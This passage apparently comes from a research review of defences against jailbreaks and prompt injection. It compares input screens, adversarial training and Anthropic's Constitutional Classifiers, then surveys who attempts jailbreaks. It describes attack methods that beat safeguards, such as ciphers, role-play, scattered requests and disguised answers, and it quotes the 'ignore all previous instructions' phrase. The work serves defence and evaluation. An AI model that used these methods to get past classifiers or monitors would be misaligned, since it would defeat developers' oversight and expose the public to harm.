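Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM, the best-known random-alteration method, caught 95 per cent of attacks that used machine-searched strings and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of ordinary prompts. They credit it with handling adaptive attacks, but not attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation. Changing a few characters in a request written in a less-used language doesn't change its meaning. A faithful paraphrase also preserves the meaning, including any persuasive story. *The Defense Trilemma* proves limits on this kind of gentle rewriting.

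Filters for unnatural text measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

A text's perplexity is 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token had a probability of 1 in 5,000. A filter with a limit of 1,000 would block the second text. JailbreakRadar found that this works well against meaningless strings. But an attacker can have another model write the prompt in fluent sentences with low perplexity, and a filter that blocked those would also block most customers' prompts. In Luo and Han's tests, a perplexity filter reduced the success of the five jailbreaks by only 19 per cent and lowered the score for ordinary answers by 9 per cent.

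### Screens that read only the input

A stand-alone input screen is a safety classifier that reads only the user's message. Its developers train it on harmless prompts and known attacks. Many such screens are very small. One version of Meta's PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, while the models these screens protect often have many billions.

These screens depend on attacks being recognisable from the text alone. On Luo and Han's five jailbreaks, PromptGuard reduced attack success by 54 per cent with almost no effect on ordinary answers. Two much larger screens reduced it by 70 and 80 per cent but lowered the quality score by 7 and 10 per cent. In JailbreakRadar, PromptGuard almost eliminated jailbreaks based on hand-written prompts, so its effectiveness depends on the type of attack.

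Screens also block harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Zhang and colleagues tested a screen called SelfDefend, which has a language model judge the request. SelfDefend caught 99 per cent of jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 55 per cent of these harmless prompts. Adding similar prompts to its training data lowered the false positive rate to 26 per cent. When the team did the same with other detectors, most caught fewer attacks.

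### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. These included three that change the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), three that train the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign), and four that screen for attacks (PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor).

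The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a hidden word and ignore the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign that the model is following the text instead. MELON runs a task twice, replacing the user's request with a different one the second time, and checks for actions that occur in both runs.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that revised each attack based on the defended system's responses, and gave them large computing budgets. The table shows their results for seven defences protecting an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker tried to make the assistant take a harmful action, such as sending private data to a stranger. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios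 where the search failed.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
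| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Some of its resistance therefore comes from blocking a lot of input, whether or not it is malicious.

The other defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2 per cent for fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96 per cent. Keeping MELON's workings secret gave only modest protection. On Meta's Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95 per cent when the attacker did.

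Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 participants beat every challenge. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent. With image classifiers, by contrast, algorithms that needed little compute found attacks far more effectively than people could.

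The evidence on jailbreaks is limited, because Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against harmful requests from users. They tested the other ten against prompt injection or similar attempts to redirect a task. But both jailbreak defences failed, and Luo and Han found that PromptGuard also lets many jailbreaks through even when the attacker does not adapt.

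### Training against an attacker that learns

Once a prompt-level defence fails, the attacker still has to get past the model's own refusals. Adversarial training is meant to strengthen those refusals by training the model on attacks and rewarding it for resisting. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to recognise those particular attacks, which is probably why Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign did well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones.

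The history of image classifiers suggests that the attacks should improve during training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this on a large scale by training an attacking model against several defending models at once. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and a defender earned one for resisting while still completing its task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. In smaller experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

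OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One difficult type of attack imitates the model's own reasoning. The older GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 95.9 per cent. GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4 per cent of its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 in one set of prompt-injection scenarios. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50 to 89 per cent on strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training.

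These results are much better than any prompt-level defence achieved against an adaptive attacker, but the attacker was the same model that had supplied the training attacks. The human attacks were recorded in an earlier contest, so the people who wrote them could not adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had also trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

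### Combining defences, and moving inside the model

If each defence misses different attacks, several together should miss fewer. Luo and Han tested combinations drawn from 15 defences and recommended three. They then tried the three on two newer small models, using 200 harmful requests, most of which were not in the earlier tests. They measured false positives on 250 harmless prompts written to resemble forbidden ones.

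| Combination | Fewer successes, GPT-5.4 mini | Fewer successes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input screens, a reminder and three output checks | 100% | 96% | about 8% |
| Two input screens and two output checks | 92% | 96% | 7–8% |
| Two input screens | 90% | 85% | about 1% |

The last combination uses only prompt-level defences, and a reduction of 85 to 90 per cent would be a real gain for a small business. But the combination lowered the score for ordinary answers by 6 per cent on one model and 10 per cent on the other.

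Luo and Han did not test adaptive attacks. They chose the five attacks because these worked on undefended models, and each attack was a single message. They explain that picking attacks to suit each defence could look like cherry-picking. That is a sensible rule for comparing defences fairly, but a real attacker can pick whatever works. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still got through several screens combined. The combinations may well hold up better than their parts, but we can't tell by how much from Luo and Han's figures.

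*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that works inside the model. As a language model writes, it gives different amounts of attention to different parts of the preceding text. TERM compares how widely this attention spreads during the answer with how widely it spread while the model processed the prompt. If the attention stays unusually wide, TERM weakens or reverses the changes that one layer of the network makes to the model's internal activity. On three open-weight models, it raised the average share of jailbreaks blocked from 30–41 per cent to 89–98 per cent. It wrongly refused at most 7 per cent of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Dang and colleagues tested it against seven known attacks and left adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

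Similar defences have done poorly in adaptive tests, which is a reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues attacked four earlier detectors that monitor a model's internal activity, with full access to both the model and the detector. None of the detectors caught any attacks on Vicuna, and the best caught 28 per cent on Llama 2.

Zhang and colleagues' own detector follows a prompt through all the model's layers and checks how close it stays to known harmless prompts. Under an attack designed against it, it still caught 76 per cent of attempts on Llama 2 and 85 per cent on Vicuna. On Vicuna, 88 per cent of attacks got a harmful answer and 15 per cent escaped detection. Zhang and colleagues multiply these shares to conclude that about 13 per cent did both. This is good evidence that a defence can withstand some adaptation. But they designed both the detector and the attack on it, and, as Nasr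 and colleagues point out, a failed attack never proves that a defence is secure.

### One channel for instructions and data

Many of these failures occur because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens, and only its training gives the operator's part priority. A well-built database program, by contrast, sends a command separately from the data a customer types, so the customer's text can't alter the command. A warning in the system prompt is just more text in the model's sequence, and an attacker can write text that overrides it.

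Nasr and colleagues did not test one group of defences, because the attacks they were using were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. With these defences, the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so a web page can't add a step. This works only for tasks that the assistant can plan in advance, and it offers little help against jailbreaks. The attacker's text in a prompt injection should never have counted as an instruction, but in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow. The service therefore can't separate out those instructions and ignore them.

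An input screen may also be too small to decode a cipher that the model can decode, and the impossibility results on weaker filters rest on this gap. A screen of any size has to classify a message without the model's answer, and often without information about the situation. A request for an office assistant to delete a file could be routine or disastrous, depending on the file and who wrote the request. Many of the attacks that got past the screens in *The Attacker Moves Second* looked just as ordinary. A screen strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate work.

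### Does it help to raise the cost?

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. If it makes attacks slow and expensive, most people will give up, even if an expert with a large budget still succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* does not refute this, because Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether defences can be broken, not how hard it is to break them. They also accept that screens can usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

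The query counts reported by Nasr and colleagues give a rough measure of how much the defences slow an attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised the median number of queries from 13 to 14. Even PIGuard raised it only to 46, which a script can send in minutes. The defences did more for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75 to 47 per cent within a limit of 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that attackers allowed more queries would overcome this, but they did not test it.

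The contest results were similarly uneven. MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded on five of six models, in one case from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. With PromptGuard in place, the share was higher on five of six models. The contestants varied in skill and effort, so the increase doesn't show that PromptGuard helped attackers, but there is little sign that it made their attacks harder.

Training more clearly made attacks harder. In Guo and colleagues' test with paid attackers, 1.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against the original model, 0.4 per cent against the retrained one, and 0.2 per cent when a second model also checked the answers. These reductions matter most if the service can ban people, because otherwise an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If each failed attempt again carries a 1 per cent chance of losing the account, the attacker's chance of succeeding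 before being banned is 60 per cent against the original model, 29 per cent against the retrained one and 17 per cent with the check. With bans, a defence that is far from perfect can therefore be quite effective.

Copying weakens the argument that defences help by making jailbreaking harder. If one expert spends a month finding a universal jailbreak and publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found against one model did not always work on others, so a published attack may not work on other models, but people can still use it on the original target. The developer can then block the published version, and screens are good at recognising known prompts. How much harder the defence makes jailbreaking for ordinary users therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds.

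How useful a screen is also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A cheap screen that stops nine attempts in ten helps a shop a lot if the aim is to keep its assistant from insulting customers. It is less useful when attackers want help with a biological weapon, because those most worth stopping are also the most likely to keep trying, and a single success could be enough.

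## How separate classifiers have held up under organised attack

Some safety classifiers read the model's answers as well as the user's prompts. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. The published tests cover requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack both generations of the system.

### Turning written rules into screens

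*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The developer starts by writing a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The chemistry list permits explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted part, the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

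Next, a language model without safety training writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developer multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply extra harmless questions. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

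The developer then trains two language models on this material as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message and learns to block both forbidden requests and attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to the output classifier.

The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the service can't take back a stop, what counts is the highest estimate so far:

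score after token T = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T)

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates for the first four tokens of a harmless answer about pesticides are 0.1, 0.3, 0.85 and 0.2. The classifier stops the answer at the third token, even though the fourth estimate would have been well below the threshold. Long answers are more likely to contain a stray high estimate like this.

### The two versions of 2025

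The best-known results from 2025 come from two versions of the system. One withstood thousands of hours of attack, and the other needed little extra compute and rarely refused harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues tested the first version, a prototype, through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws). They invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, but claim only "over 3,000" because the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues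 required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Like PIGuard, one of the prompt-level defences, it resisted attacks partly by blocking a large share of all inputs.

The attackers' best reports mostly relied on weaknesses in the grading. Some attackers reworded a forbidden question until it was almost innocent, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. Participants also found a bug in the surrounding software, which work on the classifiers alone would not have exposed. It let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

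The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 per cent with the classifiers. The 86 per cent figure is high partly because Sharma and colleagues had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training.

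In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the second version refused about 19 more than the unguarded model did, a difference of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. When Sharma and colleagues combined the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 per cent, so covering more subjects probably meant blocking more harmless requests.

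Some of the 10,000 prompts were designed to get round classifiers, but this was still a static test.

### A week of public attack

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers, and later added cash prizes. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one at a time. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and 339 got past at least the first question. Those 339 spent an estimated 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

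Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing incriminating words with harmless ones, all already well-known types of attack.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness. Both points are fair, but the second holds only if Anthropic notices the attack. Real attackers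 also wouldn't be limited to a week, as the participants were.

### Reading the question and answer together

Further attacks on the first generation exploited the fact that each classifier read only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material, which the input classifier would pass, and have the model put them together. Or the attacker could have the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the question would understand it. The attacks also reduced the quality of the answers, but this jailbreak tax varied so much that attackers could probably find versions where it was small.

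Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which processes the question and then checks the answer in the context of that question. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about disguised answers therefore does not apply to it.

The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the old pair because a larger model now had to process every answer. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only about a tenth of it to the more expensive one. Together with more efficient models and software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the single exchange classifier.

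The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. The guarded model already produces long lists of internal numbers for every token as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all the layers of an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

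Two changes to the training made the probe accurate enough. The first was to average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a stray high score on one odd word isn't enough to flag an answer.

The second deals with a problem in the labels, which apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one both begin with advice to wear gloves. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared opening a one-half probability of harm, even though the advice is harmless. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, which lets it treat the opening as harmless until something harmful follows.

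If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses the guarded model's internal activity, while the classifier uses the text.

### What the second generation gained

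Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each design, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 pair. The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 pair = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pair, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
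| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing doesn't depend on the attackers' skill. The final system uses about 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, which used the most of the four designs, and about 29 times less than the 2025 pair. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1 per cent for traffic to its Claude Opus 4 model.

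The improvement in the refusal rate also depends on the comparison. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, the final system refused 0.05 per cent, far below the 0.38 points reported earlier. But the rebuilt 2025 pair refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement came from something other than the new architecture. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

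The evidence that the final system resists attacks better is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. They found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model, whereas four attacks on the rebuilt 2025 pair had done so. At the old pair's rate of flaws, however, 198,000 queries would be expected to turn up between three and four, and if flaws appear at random, there would still be a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

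Results also depended on who the attackers were. Against the two-classifier design, paid participants found no jailbreak that produced answers matching an unguarded model's on every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* later reported that, in Anthropic's own test, an automated attack evaded deployed classifiers on 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology prompts.

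That result is based on few prompts. It also covers only the classifiers, so it doesn't show whether account monitoring would have caught the attacker. Even so, it means that 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak can't support a claim that the classifiers are secure.

### Hours of expert time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading models in partnership with their developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

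Successful attacks now take longer. AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that it attacked with requests about biological misuse. It broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much expert effort, and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The comparison covers one pair of systems in one of the best-defended fields, so it doesn't measure a general rate of progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's red team, gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. One would expect a gap that wide where a developer has trained extra classifiers for a few subjects and relies on the model's own refusals for the rest.

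More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

The Institute's team has continued to succeed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Two months later, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000. Six hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less, but the results are compatible because FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, and getting some hacking tips is easier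 than finding a technique that works across a whole field.

### Classifiers on the newest models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model performed only about as well as the weaker Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because its classifiers route those tasks to Opus 4.8.

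Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that testers found no jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less serious ones. It also reports a wider safety margin than Fable 5 had at launch and fewer false positives. Both are possible if the classifier gets better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance for honest users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. The cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The commentary also notes that every successful attack in the card's tests ran on the fallback model, so how well the service is protected depends partly on how well that weaker model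 can refuse.

Outside counts also suggest improvement. 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* counts the jailbreaks in the bug-bounty programme's catalogue that worked on successive Anthropic models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is an undercount because 0DIN had to cut its testing short, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The test was also static, so it doesn't measure how the models hold up against attackers who adapt.

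### When almost every user is harmless

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent, most of the exchanges a classifier blocks can be harmless if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. At that rate, the classifier blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges. Even if it also blocks all 100 harmful ones, only about 2 per cent of its blocks are correct.

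In general, if h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = (h × s) ÷ (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

The table applies this to three rates, assuming that the classifier catches every harmful exchange.

| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
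|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 0.3% |
| 5.5% | about 550,000 | 0.02% |

The last rate is roughly the share of traffic that the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system passed to the second classifier. The probe does not block anything by itself.

A single block is therefore poor evidence that a user means harm, and a company that banned people after one block would mostly ban harmless users. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence. If false positives were equally likely for every user, a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges would have about a one in 6,000 chance of being blocked five or more times.

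False positives affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A toxicologist whose questions set off the classifier 1 per cent of the time should expect ten blocks in 1,000 exchanges, and may look much like a persistent attacker. Anthropic's partial remedy is to vet such users, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos.

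### What a failed attack can prove

Failed attacks can't prove that a defence is secure, but they can help estimate an upper limit on how often similar attacks would succeed. If n independent attempts all fail, and each had the same chance of success, that chance is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system, the limit is about 1.5 universal jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts, so a script that made a million similar attempts might still find up to 15.

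Attackers learn from their failures, so real attempts are neither independent nor alike. In Anthropic's public challenge, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but there were four successes against the same classifiers in the remaining two. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it, so a low success rate per attempt is a poor guide to the danger.

A failed effort supports a narrower claim, that people with certain skills, access and rewards did not succeed in a given time. That can be quite reassuring for a developer worried about lone amateurs, but less so for one worried about a state or a well-funded group, to whom a $15,000 prize would mean little. FAR.AI's estimate of $14,000 is useful because it expresses a failure as a minimum cost, which a company can compare with what an attacker might be willing to spend.

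Whether the 2025 prototype failed depends on the definition of failure. No participant got it to answer all ten questions in full, but the best got full answers to six. Sharma and colleagues argue that the prototype still protects against projects with many steps. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6 per cent. The argument is good if the attacker needs the model for every step. An attacker who can look up seven of the steps in a textbook needs only three from the model, and the chance of getting those is about 22 per cent.

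Tests of repaired classifiers have the same limits as the original tests. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a retrained classifier for Fable 5 blocks one notorious technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but that figure covers only the technique the classifier was retrained to stop.

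## Who attempts jailbreaks in practice, how and why

Most of the attackers described so far were researchers or people a developer had invited or paid. Evidence about everyone else comes from prompts that users posted online, a survey, interviews, logs that criminals exposed by mistake, and companies' reports on accounts they banned. The people in these sources have very different aims, and most use simple methods.

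### Prompts that users shared

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them. In the earliest popular type, users told ChatGPT to play a character free of its developer's rules.

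Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79 per cent did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active of these shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Shen and colleagues conclude that most people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. However, someone who wanted to avoid notice could have opened a new account for each post.

The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 groups of similar texts. Most groups were small, each shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The 11 largest were each shared by an average of 24 accounts over 208 days. New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about three weeks later. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one such group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer that monitors only public forums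 will therefore learn of some attacks months late.

GPT-3.5 answered 41 per cent of forbidden questions when the researchers asked plainly and 69 per cent when they added a shared jailbreak. After OpenAI updated the model in November 2023, 71 per cent of the jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48 to 86 per cent, so the update had mostly blocked the familiar wording.

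Users could copy a jailbreak without understanding it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded prompts and voted on whether they worked, with the most popular listed first. In a study with 92 participants, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) found that some people with no training in computing could write their own jailbreaks for the models of the time, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better.

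*PrompTrend* (2025), a newer collection, suggests that shared prompts have lost most of their effectiveness. In it, 43 per cent of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord. These worked 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for those from Reddit and 1.3 per cent for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. The models and scoring differ from those of 2023, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but Franco's tests of fixed templates also suggest a decline.

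### How many ordinary users try

Collections of prompts can't show how many people use them. The best estimate comes from Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). In June and July 2024 they screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults, then analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Chatbots had refused to do a task for 351 of them, and 231 had tried to get the refused answer anyway. That is 28 per cent of those who answered the question, and about two-thirds of those who had met a refusal.

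Among them, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment, and 120 wanted particular information, with some giving more than one reason. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these attempts better than "jailbreaking".

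The survey's definition of jailbreaking covers any effort to get past a refusal, including rewording a question that the chatbot should have answered. The survey relied on people's own accounts and didn't record whether the attempts worked. It is good evidence that attempts are common, but it doesn't show how often people try to get something dangerous.

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 test prompts built from conversations that users had with a social chatbot and posted on a Korean forum. Some users were testing the chatbot or treating it as a game, while others tried to "tame" it or start a sexual conversation.

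*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined more than two million conversations and found that jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary chats. It also found no increase in their complexity over time, although an arms race between users and developers would be expected to produce one. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that real users combined more tactics in each message than several automated attack methods did. These findings can both be true, because a person can combine a joke, a disclaimer and a story in everyday language.

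Public collections of conversations probably exaggerate how common jailbreaking is. Many come from sites that let people chat anonymously, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that jailbreak attempts are typically more frequent there than on commercial services.

### What enthusiasts say about their motives

Interviews can explain people's motives in more detail than a survey can. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They started with those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, an artist, a student and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. The interviewers asked people to describe jailbreaking in their own words and to demonstrate it. They then searched almost 27 hours of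 recordings for recurring themes, to build a theory from the interviews rather than test an existing one.

Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described unintentionally getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. Most who didn't do this professionally spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Some used the models to make art, and others set themselves challenges, such as getting a model to suggest crimes.

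Many also had a public purpose. One wanted people, including OpenAI's chief executive, to stop believing that the company had its models under control. Another worried that businesses would build unsafe products unless someone showed them the attacks. Some participants were also paid for this work or hoped to be, and many liked the attention their posts received.

Participants often judged harm by who was affected. One thought it was not a big problem if a private chatbot said something rude that only the user would see, but objected to tricking a public bot into insulting other people.

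Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but this finding partly reflects whom they interviewed. They studied people who published their attacks, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews are therefore good evidence about enthusiasts but very weak evidence about criminals.

Enthusiasts have also influenced professional research. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers commonly said they took up the subject after seeing users get around safeguards and post the results.

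*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes another public-interest motive. Social media users who suspect that an account is automated sometimes try to override its instructions so that its reply exposes it as a bot. This is closer to a direct prompt injection than to a jailbreak, because the users are working against whoever runs the bot and the reply needn't contain anything the model's developer forbids.

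### Logs that attackers left exposed

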